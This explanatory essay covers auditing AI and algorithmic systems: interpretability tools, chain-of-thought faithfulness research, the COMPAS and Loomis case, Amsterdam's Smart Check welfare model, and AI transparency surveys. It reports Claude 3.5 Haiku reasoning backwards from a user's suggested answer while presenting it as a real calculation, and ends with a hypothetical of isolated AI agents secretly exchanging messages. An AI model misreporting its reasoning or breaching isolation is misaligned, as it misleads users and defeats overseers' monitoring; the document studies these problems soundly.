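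Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether tools that describe a model's activations in words could help predict such results. An AI predictor received a conversation and a proposed edit, and predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the difference was 15 points or less. Some predictors could also consult one of three such tools.

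None of the tools improved the predictions, even when Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with predictors from three companies, varied the settings and had another AI model spend a night trying to improve how the predictor used each tool. All three tools had helped in earlier games with planted behaviours, which suggests that success in such games is weak evidence that a tool will help with ordinary faults.

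The predictors paid attention to the tools and sometimes gave better answers because of them, but misleading descriptions cancelled out these gains. The descriptions usually mentioned both the thing that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but hardly ever connected the two. For one of the tools, an AI judge found an explicit statement of cause in only 0.6 percent of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour. For example, a list of active concepts might show an auditor that "address" and "refusal" were both present while a model read an application, but both would be expected because the application contains an address and the model refused it.

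Karvonen and colleagues let the predictors read activations but not change them, because a predictor that could alter the model or the prompt could more or less run the experiment instead of predicting its result. The strongest evidence in Lindsey and colleagues' study came from changing activations, as in the swap of Texas for California, so the two sets of results don't conflict. An auditor is free to change the model or the prompt. The easiest reliable way to find out whether an applicant's address mattered, for example, may be to change the address and run the model again.

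### Reasoning that anyone can read

Published weights are complete but hard to understand. A chain of thought, the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer, is easy to read but may not describe what produced the answer. As evidence, it resembles the post-hoc explanations that other tools add to opaque models, except that the model writes it before answering and may use it to reach the answer.

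Lindsey and colleagues compared two pieces of written reasoning by Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one, the model needed the square root of 0.64 and wrote that it had found the square root of 64. Features for that step were active, so the account was faithful as far as they could tell from the trace. In the other, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't easily calculate. It wrote that it had done the calculation, but the trace contained no sign of one. Lindsey and colleagues caution that the model could have calculated in a way their method doesn't detect.

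The evidence is stronger in a third case. The model had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user said he had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The trace shows that it had worked backwards from the user's answer, since 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, and then presented the result as a calculation. When the researchers suggested other answers, the written reasoning consistently arrived at those. In the square root problem, suggesting a wrong answer did not change the result.

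A reader would have found no fault in the third chain of thought, because each step follows from the one before. But a judge could have exposed it without tracing the model's computation, by changing the user's suggestion and seeing the answer change to match. Much of the research on this problem also works this way. Researchers add a hint to a question, such as a suggested answer, and check whether the model's answer changes when they remove it. If it does, the hint influenced the answer, and a faithful account of the reasoning should mention it.

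Tests with planted hints may make methods for getting models to explain themselves look better than they are. Karvonen and colleagues cite work by Hase and Potts in which one method improved results by 35 percentage points on questions with hints but only 2 points on a more general set. Karvonen and colleagues also looked at ordinary prompts and found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even with the chain of thought available. Some of the written reasoning was unfaithful even without planted hints. A judge who reads a model's reasoning should therefore treat it as a source of ideas about what to test.

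Training may make models better at describing themselves. Karvonen and colleagues showed models their own past answers and trained them to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would have changed the answer. The models became substantially better at this, including on kinds of prompt they weren't trained on. They may not be observing their own workings, since a model could also learn from examples which edits usually matter. The researchers got mixed results when they trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words. Such explanations would be more useful to an auditor than predictions about edits, because an auditor can test a known edit directly but could use help thinking of other possible causes.

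## Deployed systems where disclosure and comprehension came apart

People who judge a system in use can examine only what its owner, a court or a public-records law lets them see. Unlike researchers who plant a fault in a model, they don't know in advance what an audit ought to find. COMPAS is a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Northpointe, the company behind it, kept the formula secret even though it may be quite simple. Amsterdam let outsiders examine Smart Check, a comprehensible model for screening welfare applications, then abandoned it after a trial. The companies that make the most capable language models disclose little about them and don't fully understand them.

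These systems are not a representative sample. COMPAS is famous because a defendant appealed and a news organisation accused the score of racial bias. Smart Check is well documented because Amsterdam was proud of it. Lighthouse Reports says in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* that it had fought for over a year to get such material in other investigations, while Amsterdam complied at once. An agency with something to hide is less likely to do that, and a system that nobody complains about rarely attracts reporters. Case reports can therefore prove that something is possible, such as a comprehensible model failing in use, but not how often it happens or whether disclosure usually leads to better verdicts.

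### A score that defendants cannot recalculate

COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of committing another crime. Northpointe keeps the weights secret but has described the general form of the calculation, which Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reproduce. For violent crime, it amounts to

raw score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

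The last three terms summarise answers to a questionnaire. If this description is right, COMPAS is a weighted sum like the loan rule. Rudin and colleagues call it complicated because it collects 137 variables. Checking a score by hand would be tedious, but someone with the formula and the answers could do it.

Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a risk assessment tool, rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The sentencing judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. Loomis appealed, partly because he couldn't check the score's accuracy without the formula and weights, which were secret.

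In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin agreed that Loomis couldn't review how the risk assessment tool COMPAS calculated risk, but ruled against him because he had seen the same report as the sentencing judge. The report included 21 questions and answers about his record, so he could correct any wrong answer or argue that other evidence contradicted the score. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) reports that the vote was 7–0 and that the developer said he hadn't designed COMPAS for sentencing. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

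Correcting an answer does little for a defendant who doesn't know the formula. Rudin and colleagues describe Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who found a mistake on his COMPAS form after he had been refused parole. He couldn't get the decision changed because he couldn't show that the mistake had affected his score. Similarly, a loan applicant who didn't know the points rule could prove that the lender had wrongly recorded a missed payment, but not that the mistake was why she was refused the loan.

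The secrecy also left the two sides in Loomis's case arguing about what COMPAS did. Loomis claimed that it treated being male as a risk factor. The state replied that it only compared each offender with others of the same sex. Northpointe could have told the justices which was true, but the court refused the company's brief, over the objection of one justice who wrote separately in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*. The court concluded that using gender made the scores more accurate either way, and that Loomis hadn't proved that gender influenced his sentence.

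The court dealt with the secrecy mainly by limiting how much the score could matter. Judges may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, or treat it as the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision. They must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report containing a COMPAS score must include a warning to judges that the weights are secret, that nobody had yet validated the score for Wisconsin's population, and that some studies raise questions about whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk.

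These limits work only if judges can separate the score from everything else they know. The sentencing judge cited Loomis's history and his risk scores as separate reasons. Northpointe's guide describes the scores as based largely on criminal history, so the judge may have counted the same arrests twice. Rudin and colleagues, however, found only a weak connection between criminal history and the general score. A judge who doesn't know the formula can't tell which is right. Any double counting may not have changed the sentence, since the judge later said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Nine years after the Loomis ruling, the CJEU was stricter about credit scores, ruling in C-203/22 that a trade secret can't automatically defeat a request for an explanation.

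### Guessing the formula from its results

Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct part of COMPAS from public records in Broward County, Florida. They had none of the answers behind two of the five summaries that feed into the scores, so they looked for the lowest score at each age instead of simply fitting a formula.

According to Northpointe's description, age and age at first arrest are the only inputs that lower a score. The lowest scores should therefore belong to people with no earlier arrests and the least risky answers to everything else. Their age at first arrest equals their current age, and the other terms add nothing. That leaves −(w₁ + w₂) × age, so the lowest scores should form a straight line when plotted against age. In the data, however, the lowest general scores fall by about 0.056 points a year up to the age of 33, by 0.032 between 33 and 50, and by 0.021 after that.

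This suggests that Northpointe's description is wrong, but doesn't prove it. The method assumes that, for most ages, at least one person in the data had the least risky answer to every question. If nobody over 50 did, the lowest scores at those ages would be too high, and the line would bend even if the formula were linear. Rudin and colleagues checked the assumption where they had data and acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify the result.

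ProPublica, the news organisation that accused COMPAS of bias, found that Black defendants received higher scores than white defendants even after allowing for age, sex and criminal history. Its calculation assumed that age had a straight-line effect on the score. Black defendants in the county were younger (median age 27, compared with 33 for white defendants), so a calculation that got the effect of age wrong could attribute some of it to race. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their own estimate of the effect of age and found that race barely helped to predict the rest of the score. They suggest that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most. But their conclusion also rests on assumptions about a secret formula, and outsiders can't settle the disagreement.

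They contrast COMPAS with a rule that anyone can read: predict an arrest within two years if the defendant is 24 or younger, and otherwise predict none. Among people who were not arrested again, the rule wrongly labels Black defendants as future offenders about 10 percentage points more often than white defendants. ProPublica had treated a gap of this kind as evidence that COMPAS was unfair. The cause of the gap is obvious in the age rule, so people can argue about whether age should count at all, whereas with COMPAS they first have to argue about what the formula is.

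Outsiders also can't tell why a particular person received a given score. One man with 14 earlier charges, including aggravated assault with a deadly weapon, had the lowest possible score for violence. A clerk may have entered his record incorrectly, or the program may have left something out. Rudin and colleagues think it unlikely that favourable answers about work or education could have lowered his score that far, but they can't rule it out.

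Keeping COMPAS secret doesn't seem to have made its predictions more accurate. Short rules based on age, sex and past crimes predict about as well, and Rudin and colleagues point out that a judge could memorise some of these models and apply them without a calculator. They accept that trade secrets normally reward companies for research, but argue that courts don't need that incentive when academics will produce equally accurate models for free. The simple models are not necessarily fairer, since one based on age and the number of past crimes did just as badly as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

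### An open model that failed in its pilot

Amsterdam's caseworkers read every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city official's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city hoped Smart Check would send fewer people to investigators and find more applications with real errors.

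Smart Check is an explainable boosting machine. Like the comprehensible model in the heart attack study, it adds up separate contributions from its inputs, so people can see how much each one raises or lowers the result. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The city left out sex, nationality and age. It gave journalists several versions of the model, and they invented an applicant to see what score Smart Check would give.

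The city disclosed much more than is usual for deployed systems, and its model was comprehensible, but the code and documents weren't enough for an audit. Lighthouse Reports couldn't verify the city's claims without data on real applicants, which the city couldn't legally share, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and returned totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the figures, but the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results.

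The totals show how the first version treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. An applicant counts as wrongly flagged if the application didn't warrant an investigation.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Who fares worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
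| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

The city chose to equalise the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Someone who cared most about how often a flag is correct would have chosen the last row and concluded that the model was harder on Dutch applicants. A model that wrongly flags anyone can't equalise all four rows when the groups differ in the share of applications that warrant investigation, so a judge has to choose which row to use and can't settle that by reading the model.

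To reduce the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had warranted investigation, it gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western ones. It did the reverse for applications that had not warranted investigation. When it tested the new version on the same recent applications, the gap by nationality had almost disappeared. The city then used the model on new applications in mid-2023.

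| Finding | How people learned it |
|---|---|
| No input stated an applicant's sex, nationality or age | From the model and its documents |
| More than half of the training cases carried the label "worth investigating", though caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people | From the documents and the city's records |
| The first version was about 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones | From a test on recent applications, with no consequences for applicants |
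| Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals | From the caseworkers' results |
| In the pilot, the new version was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others | From the results in use |
| In the pilot, the model flagged more people than intended and was hardly better at finding real errors | From the results in use |

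A reader of the documents could have suspected that the model would flag too many people, because it had learned from cases in which errors were far more common. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the 0.56 threshold. It finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain, even with access to the model. In *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, Kim and Doshi-Velez (2021) draw the same general distinction between information about how people built a system, which suggests where problems may lie, and monitoring of its results, which shows whether they have occurred.

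Monitoring is also limited because someone has to decide in advance what to measure. The city never checked whether applicants had children. Lighthouse Reports did, and found that the model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that the correction for nationality had widened the gap. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, worried about combinations of characteristics. If a model wrongly flags 20 percent of Dutch men and non-Dutch women, but 10 percent of Dutch women and non-Dutch men, and the four groups are equal in size, the rate is 15 percent for men, women, Dutch applicants and non-Dutch applicants alike, which hides the problem. The journalists received results only for single characteristics, so they couldn't check for this.

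The pilot's results are also uncertain. Smart Check processed nearly 1,600 applications. If half came from women and the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of all applicants, a 22 percent difference would mean it wrongly flagged 132 women and 108 men. A model that treated both sexes alike would produce a gap at least that large by chance about one time in ten. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing and said the city couldn't "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating.

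The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain because accounts of the pilot conflict. The Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed the same applications during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports says the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, any comparison has to use caseworkers' results from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

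The official responsible for social affairs stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consulting firm Deloitte, which had approved the project. The city went back to caseworkers, though its own analysis had found that their decisions were biased against women and Dutch nationals. It has postponed a promised report on that bias several times.

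The Participation Council, a 15-member group of benefit recipients and advocates, learned of the plan in 2021. It persuaded the city to drop age and several other inputs, which it could do because the city had disclosed what the model would use. But in March 2022, long before the pilot, the council called for an end to the whole experiment, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. That objection would apply equally to a perfectly comprehensible, unbiased model.

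The public Algorithm Register can still mislead a resident who looks up Smart Check today. Its *Researchworthiness* entry lists the model as out of use, but also includes claims that the model judges applications better than staff do and treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. Those claims date from before the pilot. The city last edited the entry in September 2025, almost two years after it stopped using the model, without adding the pilot's results.

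### Language models and the people who rely on them

Amsterdam could show outsiders a model they could read. Developers of frontier language models cannot, and many also withhold basic facts. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored developers on 100 indicators since 2023. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026), which calls the index the Openness Index, reports that the average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025. Companies disclose particularly little about their training data, and many don't publish a model's size or architecture.

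An average can fall because an index covers different companies or uses harder questions, so this figure doesn't prove that any one developer has become more secretive. A high score also wouldn't mean that anyone understood the model.

Smith and colleagues asked 400 people what they needed to know about generative AI and what information they thought was available. The survey covered 13 kinds of information, from cited sources and confidence indicators to independent audits. Respondents included builders, who develop AI systems or put them into products.

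| | 250 end-users | 94 builders | 56 policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average importance, from 0 to 100 | 82 | 84 | 83 |
| Average share who said the information was available | 47% | 65% | 60% |
| Knew of or had used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |
| Said current practice met their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |

The groups rated the information about equally important, so the difference lies in what they thought was available. Some of that difference may come from knowing where to look. System cards, in which developers describe a model's tests, limits and risks, are public, but most end-users hadn't heard of them. The survey measured people's beliefs about the tools they used, and they were often uncertain. 121 respondents couldn't say whether independent audits were available. The researchers recruited the 56 policymakers mainly through their own contacts, so this group may not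 be typical.

All three groups cared most about whether answers were accurate and whether their data stayed private. Builders were more likely than end-users to put understanding how a system works among their top concerns. For end-users, the largest gap between importance and availability, 55 points, was for information about how confident the system was. The share of end-users who wanted to know a system's limits rose from 12 percent for an everyday question to 44 percent for a health question. Someone deciding whether to act on medical advice needs to know whether the answer is likely to be wrong. Disclosure and research into a model's workings help her only if someone turns them into that kind of information, because a list of weights or features is of little use to her on its own.

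Records of what a system did can support some conclusions even when outsiders can't follow its internal computations. Suppose a developer tests several hundred AI agents that are supposed to be isolated from one another, and the logs show that they exchanged messages. An outside investigator who reads the logs can conclude that the isolation failed. The messages are weaker evidence of why the agents communicated, because a model's account of its reasons may be false. Investigators can establish even the failure of isolation only if the developer keeps such logs and lets outsiders read them.
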